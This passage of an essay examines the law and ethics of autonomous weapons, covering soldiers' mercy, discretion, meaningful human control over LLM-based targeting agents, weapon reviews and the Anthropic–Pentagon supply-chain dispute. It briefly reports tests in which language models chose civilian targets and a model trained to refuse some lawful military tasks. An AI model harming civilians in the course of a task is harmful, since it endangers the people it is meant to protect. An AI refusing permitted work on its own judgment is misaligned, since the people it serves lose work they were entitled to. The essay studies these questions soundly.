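The law also doesn't settle who on each side should make the choice. An officer may order her gunners to fire on every rocket truck they see, and military discipline then obliges them to obey, even though the law of war does not. A machine that follows the same order takes no legal right away from the gunners, but it removes their practical ability to hold back, miss on purpose or report that they saw nothing.

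### Walzer's naked soldiers

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) collected five accounts by soldiers who hesitated or refused to kill an unready enemy. The poet Wilfred Owen wrote home in 1917 about a lone German who ran towards his unit with his head down and his arms stretched out. He looked so funny that nobody offered to shoot him, and the unit soon took him prisoner. In the same war, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

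George Orwell held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan told one of his men to scare away a German who was wandering about in the sunrise. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, was aiming at an Austrian officer when the officer lit a cigarette, which made Lussu want one too. Lussu did not fire, and his corporal would not either.

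None of these killings would have broken the rules of war, and Walzer thinks they would also have been morally justified. Even in his bath, a soldier belongs to a class of people who train for war, carry weapons and fight on command. Even if he had few options, he has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". Walzer therefore treats sparing him as a kindness, not a duty. He compares it to acts that go beyond what morality requires, although the soldiers who held their fire did less than the rules allowed.

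Orwell did not shoot at an enemy who was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". Walzer notices that Orwell did not feel like shooting, which is different from thinking that he ought not to shoot. Walzer still thinks such refusals are close to the heart of the rules of war. In his view, an enemy who tries to kill a soldier sets himself apart from that soldier only for a time, and ordinary acts such as smoking or bathing make him a fellow human being again.

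This kindness could be costly. Trevelyan's sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. A machine with orders to attack every lawful target would have avoided that risk by firing. (The bather might have been luckier with a machine, since one that recognises soldiers by their uniforms would have had little to go on.)

### Is the choice valuable in itself?

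Shany and Shereshevsky use these stories but try not to rest their case on compassion, because soldiers who can feel pity can also feel hatred. They think it matters that a person could hold back, whether out of pity, confusion or whim. They quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who wants to protect "the freedom not to pull the trigger". They also argue that human dignity includes a belief that our lives are not entirely scripted, and that people facing an autonomous weapon can no longer hope that the attacker will change his mind.

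The point about hope applies to fewer cases than they suggest. Graves's bather did not know that anyone was aiming at him, and people in a building can hope for little from a pilot who has already released his bomb. The argument applies best where the attacker can see the target and the target knows it.

Valuing an uncertain outcome for its own sake also raises a problem. A programmer could have the weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random. Nobody could then predict how an encounter would end, and every target would have some reason to hope, but few people would think this restored what was missing. What Shany and Shereshevsky value must therefore be a person's decision, not just uncertainty. That is easy to understand when the person acts from pity, but it is harder to see why a soldier's whim is worth more than a random number, particularly to the target.

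### Looking for a legal basis

Shany and Shereshevsky want the law to require "meaningful human control", by which they mean that a person can intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging its target. They acknowledge that it is hard to find a rule in the law of armed conflict that explicitly requires this. One possible basis is the Martens clause, which refers to the laws of humanity.

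Shany and Shereshevsky compare this approach with guidance the Red Cross published in 2009. The Red Cross relied on humanity and military necessity to argue that attackers must use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, for example by capturing someone instead of killing him. Important states and commentators largely rejected that argument. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that governments could interpret military necessity just as broadly, perhaps to justify refusing relief supplies.

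Shany and Shereshevsky think human rights law offers a firmer basis. In a comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that states should not develop and use any autonomous weapon lacking human compassion and judgement unless they had established that its use would respect that right. In war, however, the law of armed conflict normally takes priority because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the law of armed conflict does not address how these weapons affect dignity, much as it barely addresses data protection, so human rights law can fill the gap.

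This reading is possible, but they admit that human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions in battle, and that the Committee raised difficult questions without answering them. They would prefer states to write new rules.

They also accept that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that benefit could outweigh the loss of choice, and they suggest that a state should have to show this in a legal weapons review. Their moral argument would also be weaker against a weapon that sometimes held its fire when the law allowed it to attack, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

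The argument from choice mostly does not apply to decision-support systems, because an officer can still reject a recommendation. Shany and Shereshevsky think this formal ability is enough, even under pressure to agree. They point out that courts hold soldiers responsible for crimes they commit under heavy pressure. They also doubt that people always defer to software, and cite an experiment in which national security experts were less willing to start military action when AI had analysed the intelligence.

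But their argument about the gap between permitted and actual harm does apply to decision-support systems. Software that finds ten times as many lawful targets can bring the harm an army does closer to the legal limit, even if a person freely approves every strike.

### A duty to decide each case

*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) argues that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Lieblich presented the argument to UN experts in Geneva in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016). He observes that most wars are now fought between a powerful state and a weaker armed group, often on territory that no government properly controls. He argues that the state in such wars holds power over individual civilians much as officials do at home, so it should accept some of the limits that administrative law places on officials.

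One of these limits is that an official with discretion must consider each case and may not bind herself in advance. Lieblich's reasons are that considering someone's case shows respect for that person and that nobody can foresee every situation well enough to decide it beforehand. He finds a similar idea in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. In his view, an army that launches a pre-programmed weapon has bound its discretion in advance.

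Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the code. Lieblich answers that they did so too early, before the case arose. Others say that the commander exercises discretion when she launches the weapon. He responds that if she cannot predict what the weapon will do, she has not decided the case, and if she can predict it exactly, the weapon is too simple to apply the law's complex standards. He also doesn't think it is enough for a weapon to freeze in complex situations, because recognising that a situation is complex takes discretion too.

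The dilemma is weaker where the law is easy to apply, as with a torpedo in waters where every submarine is hostile. Lieblich argues that some discretion must remain even on battlefields without civilians, since an enemy soldier may be out of the fight. But his case for the duty he describes is most persuasive for civilians, while all of Walzer's stories are about soldiers.

Lieblich cites a British case of 1971, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, for the rule against binding discretion. The company had asked for grants towards its gas cylinders, but the ministry had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25. The judges upheld the policy because a ministry could follow one as long as it would still listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, an army may give its weapons general rules, provided that either the weapon or someone supervising it can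 respond to something new after launch.

Lieblich limits his claim to machines that cannot think about their own thinking as people do. The claim plainly covers fixed programs. A language model that could detect when a case fell outside its instructions would be harder to classify, although the models that planned battles from incomplete information often failed to detect what was missing.

### Lawful and still wrong

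Walzer thinks his soldiers could have killed without doing wrong. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that many lawful killings in war are seriously wrong. In *Laws of War*, he argues that people design law to serve certain purposes but mostly discover morality. The law on how to fight gives soldiers on both sides the same permissions. McMahan believes that morality does not, because a person who wrongly attacks someone gains no right to kill the victim for fighting back.

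McMahan's examples include the soldiers who died fighting Nazi Germany. In his view, a German soldier who killed a Pole defending Poland killed wrongfully, even if he kept every rule on the conduct of war. The shooting of Orwell in 1937 shows how this view differs from Walzer's. An enemy sniper shot him through the throat, but he survived. On Walzer's account the sniper did nothing wrong by shooting an enemy soldier, whereas on McMahan's he wronged Orwell if Orwell's side was fighting justly.

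McMahan does not conclude that the law should give different permissions to the two sides, at least for now. Most soldiers believe their cause is just, so both sides would claim any permission the law gave only to the just side. He also thinks punishing soldiers for every wrongful killing of an enemy combatant would have worse results than permitting those killings.

The law can also be stricter than morality. McMahan thinks it might occasionally be right to kill a civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war, but that a legal permission to do so would be disastrous. He would like law and morality to converge eventually, and in *War Crimes and Immoral Action in War* he describes an ideal in which the law criminalizes all and only those harmful acts in war that are seriously wrong.

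If McMahan is right, a weapon that perfectly obeyed the present law would meet only a minimum standard. An invading army could use such weapons to kill 10,000 soldiers defending their homes without breaking the rules on attack. Better code could not correct this, because those rules do not depend on which side started the war.

A human soldier could refuse to take part in the invasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers in McMahan's camp think individuals should follow their conscience when it conflicts with the law. An autonomous weapon would not refuse for reasons of conscience. But McMahan says that most soldiers on the unjust side believe in their cause, and that many who have doubts will fight anyway, so their consciences may not protect many of the people they attack.

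Other philosophers reject McMahan's account, and Lazar (2017) defends conclusions closer to Walzer's, though not for Walzer's reasons. But someone who accepts Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other can still think it better to spare the rocket crew eating supper before the ceasefire.

### Can an army program restraint?

One reply is that commanders can write mercy into the rules of engagement. Lieber's instructions of 1863 told Union troops not to fire on sentries except to drive them in. An army could program its weapons to spare any unarmed soldier who is alone and not fighting. Such a rule would have saved Graves's bather because it would have bound the sergeant too. Graves's own reluctance did not save the man, since Graves could hand the rifle to someone else.

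Such limits may not last. Walzer says attempts to confine killing to open battle have never been stable, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, while the weaker side depends on ambush and surprise. An enemy who knew about a rule could also exploit it. He might send unarmed men out alone with messages, and the man Orwell spared was probably carrying one.

Another reply is that human mercy is too rare and uneven to be much of a loss. Orwell claimed that such things happened all the time in war, but Walzer does not know what evidence he had. All five of Walzer's soldiers were Europeans, and so were the enemies in their stories. If mercy depends on seeing an enemy as similar to oneself, soldiers may show less of it to people who look or dress differently. A programmed rule could at least protect everyone equally, and it might spare more people than soldiers do. (Arkin's robots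 would also hold their fire, but only when they doubted that a target was lawful, and Walzer's soldiers had no such doubt.)

A commander may also show mercy before launch, for example by limiting a weapon to empty launchers or having it expire an hour before a ceasefire. Such decisions could save far more people than a sniper's reluctance to shoot, but they cover only the situations she foresees. Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran, and no commander would have thought to list that as a reason to hold fire.

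Programmed restraint is the same as discretion only if it leads to the same decisions in cases that nobody planned for. A rule that protects unarmed soldiers who are alone and not fighting would spare the man in the bath, as a merciful soldier would. But it would not protect two armed men burying a friend, although a soldier might let them finish. It would also protect an unarmed officer walking alone to the post from which he will direct an attack on a village, although a soldier who knew this could decide to shoot him.

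A trained model might come closer. The law does not generally require an attack, so an army could add a model that could withhold fire but never authorise it, like the learned components in the architecture of Blycha and colleagues. The model might recognise the burial even if no programmer had thought of it. Sparing someone by mistake would not make an attack unlawful, but soldiers or civilians on the army's own side could die as a result. Testers could show the model and experienced soldiers the same lawful targets and compare whom they spared.

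Shany and Shereshevsky would still object that programming had determined the model's mercy in advance, and Lieblich would ask whether the model could recognise the limits of its own judgement. The man in the bath would have little reason to care about either objection if the model spared him. But a commander might be able to remove the model's mercy more easily than a soldier's, by having the setting changed in every weapon overnight.

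## Who decides what the code says, and who answers for it?

The treaties don't attach numbers to "doubt" or "excessive", so whoever enters numbers into the software is interpreting those words. An army that can change a setting in every weapon overnight can therefore change its interpretation of the law overnight. The person who chooses the numbers may be a company engineer, a staff officer or a military lawyer, and the soldier who fires the weapon may never learn that other numbers were possible.

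### One reading in every weapon

The legal scholar Laurence Diver calls the kind of control software exerts "computational legalism". His summary, COHUBICOL's *computational legalism*, starts from "strong legalism", which is related to the attitude Shklar wanted to save but harsher. Under strong legalism, citizens must follow the rules as they find them and may ask only whether an authorised institution published them. Diver argues that code puts its users in much the same position, whatever its designers believe.

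Diver's main reason is that software removes nearly all the space for interpretation that written law leaves. Somebody has to read a statute, decide what it means and then obey or enforce it. He calls this space the hermeneutic gap, and points out that it leaves people some room to disobey even in the most tyrannical state. Code both states the rule and applies it, so the designer's interpretation takes effect at once.

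Users often can't see the rule a program follows, and the program applies it too fast for them to object. Installed code also tends to stay unchanged, and one program can govern a huge number of people. Even when users can adjust the settings, they tend to treat the defaults as fixed.

Suppose a manufacturer delivers 2,000 missiles whose software classifies a person as a fighter once it calculates a 95 per cent probability that they are one. If the army had instead issued a written order to hold fire in case of doubt, hundreds of officers would have interpreted it in slightly different ways. Some would have been too willing to fire, and their colleagues or an inquiry might have told them so. The missiles all use the same threshold. If it is a good one, a civilian's life no longer depends on which officer is on duty. But if 95 per cent is too low, all 2,000 missiles have the same fault, and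 no officer has had a reason to argue about it.

Diver wrote mainly about citizens and commercial software, and his argument needs some adjustment for war. Civilians have never been able to contest an attack beforehand, under any kind of law. Soldiers and military lawyers can dispute an interpretation of the law, and courts and other governments can do so afterwards. The gap between a written rule and its application lets a soldier refuse an unlawful order, but it also lets him persuade himself that a family in a cellar are fighters. Closing that gap therefore does less harm in a device that only blocks attacks, since the soldier can still refuse an order, than in a weapon that carries them out.

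*Digisprudence* (Diver, 2022) proposes features that designers could build into software to make it legitimate. A review on the legal site Jotwell identifies contestability as the core feature. For a weapon, this could mean showing a military lawyer every threshold before an operation, along with who chose it and why, and giving her a way to get it changed. She could use this procedure to object to the 95 per cent threshold a week before a strike, but not in the last seconds.

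### When software interprets the orders

A missile's threshold at least stays the same until someone changes it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) examines agents built on large language models, whose interpretation of their orders can change from hour to hour. In such an agent, the model makes a plan, uses sensors and other programs to carry it out, checks the results and tries again until it reaches the goal.

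Davidovic's main case is data fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield. The company Anduril sells a system called Lattice that does this. She knows of no public evidence that Lattice relies on a language model, but she expects armies to want systems that do. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promised to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Days later, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

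In one of her examples, a commander thinks a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. An older system could do this only if someone had programmed the goal in advance. The agent might match a patch of blue picked up by three cameras to the hostage's clothes, then give the commander a probability that the hostage is in a particular truck.

To do this, the agent makes decisions that people used to make, such as whether to send another drone and how much evidence is enough. A written rule about human approval may not prevent this. If the rule requires the agent to consult a person when its confidence is low, the language model has to interpret "low". The agent also stores information from earlier missions. It might accept a weaker identification because tree shade changed the colour of the same kind of vehicle last week. Two scenes that look identical to an investigator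 can therefore produce different results, and he may not be able to tell whether the agent made a mistake or had information he doesn't.

Davidovic argues that human control requires, at a minimum, that human judgement be a key part of the explanation of why a target was hit. She does not think a commander's final approval is enough. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused owns the right type of gun and that someone like him was near the scene, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission explains the wrongful charge. Similarly, an agent that chooses what a commander sees may explain a strike better than the commander's approval does.

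The comparison is good, but commanders have always relied on staff who choose what to show them. If a human analyst leaves out the alibi, investigators can question him and a court can punish him. With an agent, they may find only a long record of intermediate steps that no person decided on. The police officer also withheld something decisive, whereas if an agent reliably passed on everything that mattered, the commander's judgement would still explain much of the result. So the objection depends partly on how often agents omit important facts and on whether anyone can check. Davidovic thinks nobody could check in real time without using another AI system, because there would be too many decisions to follow.

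She considers a ban unrealistic because armies and companies are already adopting these agents. She recommends new methods of testing and wants designers to keep some controls that the language model doesn't interpret. That would deliberately restore some of the rigidity that troubles Diver. For example, an army could fix the list of protected hospitals in ordinary code and let the model decide which drone to send for a closer look.

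### From programmer to reviewer to commander

Suppose one of the 2,000 missiles kills a farming family loading pipes onto a trailer. An engineer set the threshold at 95 per cent because the contract penalised missed targets. A military lawyer reviewed and approved the missile, and a commander launched it. Responsibility depends on what each of them knew and did.

| What happened | Who is mainly at fault |
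|---|---|
| The engineer lowered the threshold after the review and told nobody | The engineer or her company |
| The lawyer approved the missile for towns, although testers had tried it only in a desert | The lawyer |
| The approval covered only open country, and the commander used the missile beside a town | The commander |
| Everyone followed the approval, and the missile made an error of a kind the tests had predicted | Perhaps no individual, since the army had accepted that error rate |

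A person can be at fault without being guilty of a war crime, because courts usually convict only people who acted intentionally or knowingly, though some have accepted recklessness. The engineer may never have heard of the town, and the lawyer may only have been careless. The law on attacks focuses on the people who plan or decide on them, so the commander is the easiest of the three to hold responsible. Before she uses the missile, she has to find out what it does badly. But she can't test the software herself, so at some point she has to trust the approval.

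The last row of the table worries many critics because a family is dead and no court could convict anyone. The state may still be liable. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. But someone would have to show that the state broke a rule, and an honest mistake made after all feasible precautions may not break one. The family's relatives would also need a court willing to hear their claim.

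Arkin tried to solve this problem by tracing every lethal action back to an order that a named person had accepted. His method suits fixed rules, because a log can record who chose the 95 per cent. Davidovic argues that agents make it much harder, if not impossible, to assign responsibility, because they are more opaque and people make fewer of the decisions. Blame could then easily fall on whoever was nearest, such as an officer who had ten minutes to approve forty targets. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

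### Reviewing a weapon whose software changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons. This works well for a bullet, which does not change after the review, but the treaty does not define when an update turns a program into a new weapon.

A sensible test is whether the update could change the answer to a legal question. A clearer map display probably couldn't, but a retrained recogniser could, because it may confuse pipes with rocket tubes where the old version did not. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 90 per cent could too, because it can double the risk that a person the missile identifies as a fighter is not one. A reviewer who looked only at how much code had changed would miss this, because only one number is different.

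Directive 3000.09 sets out Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires new testing when a system changes, including through machine learning. Senior officials must also approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those they approved before. Which changes need new approval depends on how these officials interpret "substantially", so they too have a standard to apply.

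Repeated testing is expensive. Showing a very low rate of unlawful attacks takes about 3,000 trials. If the manufacturer retrains the recogniser every month and the testers repeat those trials each time, they will run about 36,000 a year. A simulator could run that many cheaply, but someone would have to show that it resembles the war.

The agents that Davidovic describes create a further difficulty because their memory can change their behaviour without any update. A reviewer may approve version 4.2 in March, but by May the weapon is running the same version with two months of battlefield memory that the reviewer never saw. An army could wipe the memory between missions, which would make the approval more reliable but the agent less useful. Or it could approve a range of behaviour and keep monitoring the agent, which works only if someone has the job of doing so and the authority to withdraw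 the agent.

### Anthropic's two limits

Commercial suppliers can also decide what military software will do. In 2026 this led to a court battle between Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks.

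The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition that gives Anthropic's account of the negotiations. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

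The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves open who decides which uses are lawful. The department's lawyers decide if the company removes its restrictions, while the company's lawyers decide if it trains its model to refuse whatever it considers unlawful. The surveillance ban has little to do with the law of war. The ban on autonomous warfare goes further than the law, which does not generally prohibit autonomous weapons, so it is rather like a rule of engagement written by a supplier for its customer.

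The department has a reasonable objection to this. Voters can't remove a company's management as they can a government, and a commander can't easily plan around software that may refuse a lawful task. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition. He may have meant the company's general terms of service, which Anthropic says it had offered to relax for the department.

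In the supplier's defence, a company can normally refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and the customer can go elsewhere. This defence is weaker if no other supplier has an equally good product, or if the software is already built into many contractors' systems. The tests in which language models sometimes chose civilian targets give some support to a limit on autonomous weapons.

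On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. National Law Review reports that Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Defence Department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. According to Freedom Bunker, the supply chain risk label is normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war.

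### Two laws and two rulings

The department had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports her finding that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and not based on a credible threat. A month later, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department.

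| | California district court | D.C. Circuit panel |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or manipulation of a product by any person |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but they held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront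 enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Part of the evidence of manipulation concerned what Anthropic might do later. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

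Diver's distinction between a text and its execution helps to explain the department's fear. A customer can break a contract that bans a use and argue about it afterwards, as a driver can with a speed limit sign. A restriction trained into the model works like a speed limiter, and the department would discover it when the model refused. But the department was in a much better position than the citizens Diver writes about, because it could negotiate, test the model before relying on it or buy another one.

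The majority's reading could also cover restrictions that keep a model within the law. A company that trained its model to refuse help with bombing a hospital would be preventing it from doing something, just as Anthropic was. The department would presumably welcome that restriction, but the word "manipulate" does not distinguish it from Anthropic's. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling presumptively extends a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. This is a fair worry about the definition, though the secretary can exclude a supplier only if he also finds that doing so is necessary for national security.

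Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems. Neither ruling decides whether autonomous weapons are lawful or who should set their limits.

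### Does the Pentagon follow its own guidelines?

If suppliers cannot insist on limits, more depends on the department's own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. In most cases, senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this requirement if there is an urgent military need.

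President Trump has described a stricter policy. Good Morning America (2026) reports that he told Time in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, and said of AI, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it". But a remark in an interview does not have the force of an order, and the directive already allows a torpedo that chooses among submarines, which his remark would rule out.

The department's leaders have mostly called for speed. A January memo said the department would become an "AI-first" force. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm done by systems that do not quite behave as people intend.

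A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how projects were following the memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most of their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

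Ten selected projects can't show how common these failings are among the other 290 or so, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work. Even so, the answers about monitoring are troubling, because reviewing software that changes does little good if nobody monitors the changes. The tenets are also easy to neglect. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, stressed that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

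Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that without the council, the department may struggle to resolve problems such as inconsistent interpretations of its guidance. Different offices can therefore build different interpretations into their software without anyone comparing them.

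The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and address the shortage of staff, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October. Congress could turn some of this guidance into law, which a defence secretary could not change alone. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that they feared the department was putting adopting AI ahead of governing it. Reed wants Congress to set standards for military AI. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports could reveal faults that a company's customers would otherwise discover one at a time.

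### Existing law or a new treaty?

Some governments and lawyers think the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. Its duties apply to the people who plan attacks, whatever tools they use. If a commander can't predict what a weapon will do among civilians, the law already forbids her to use it there, and the state should find the problem in its legal review. A new treaty might also do harm. Diplomats could choose a definition of these weapons that soon becomes outdated, or ban a weapon that would have spared more civilians than the bomb an army uses in its place. The states with the most advanced weapons could also refuse to join.

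Supporters of new law can reply that states still disagree about whether existing rules require a person to make certain evaluations, and that better compliance will not settle this disagreement. States also review their own weapons, mostly in secret, so other governments rarely learn how a programmer has defined doubt.

The 1996 limits on scattered landmines are a useful precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Minelayers already had a duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but the agreement also set a failure rate for engineers to meet, instead of letting them choose their own. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly limit how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover or what kinds of target it may attack. It could not set a similar limit on "excessive" harm, because experts don't agree on the numbers. The case for new law is therefore strongest for limits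 that a tester could measure and for rules on how much a person has to decide.

Drafting a rule about human decisions will be hard. The experts' text of December 2025, as Davidovic quotes it, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use of these weapons complies with international law. An officer who approves a target based on a picture that an agent has assembled might seem to satisfy this, although Davidovic would call her approval window dressing. To exclude such cases, the text would have to specify what the officer must know and which decisions she must make herself.

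The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could have ordered negotiations on a binding treaty at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, had wanted such a treaty finished by the end of that year. But the members decide by consensus, and they agreed only on the two-year mandate for the group of experts, who will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

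The International Committee of the Red Cross said that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It also noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention without everyone's consent, as governments did with the mine ban, but the United States and Russia might stay out of this treaty too.
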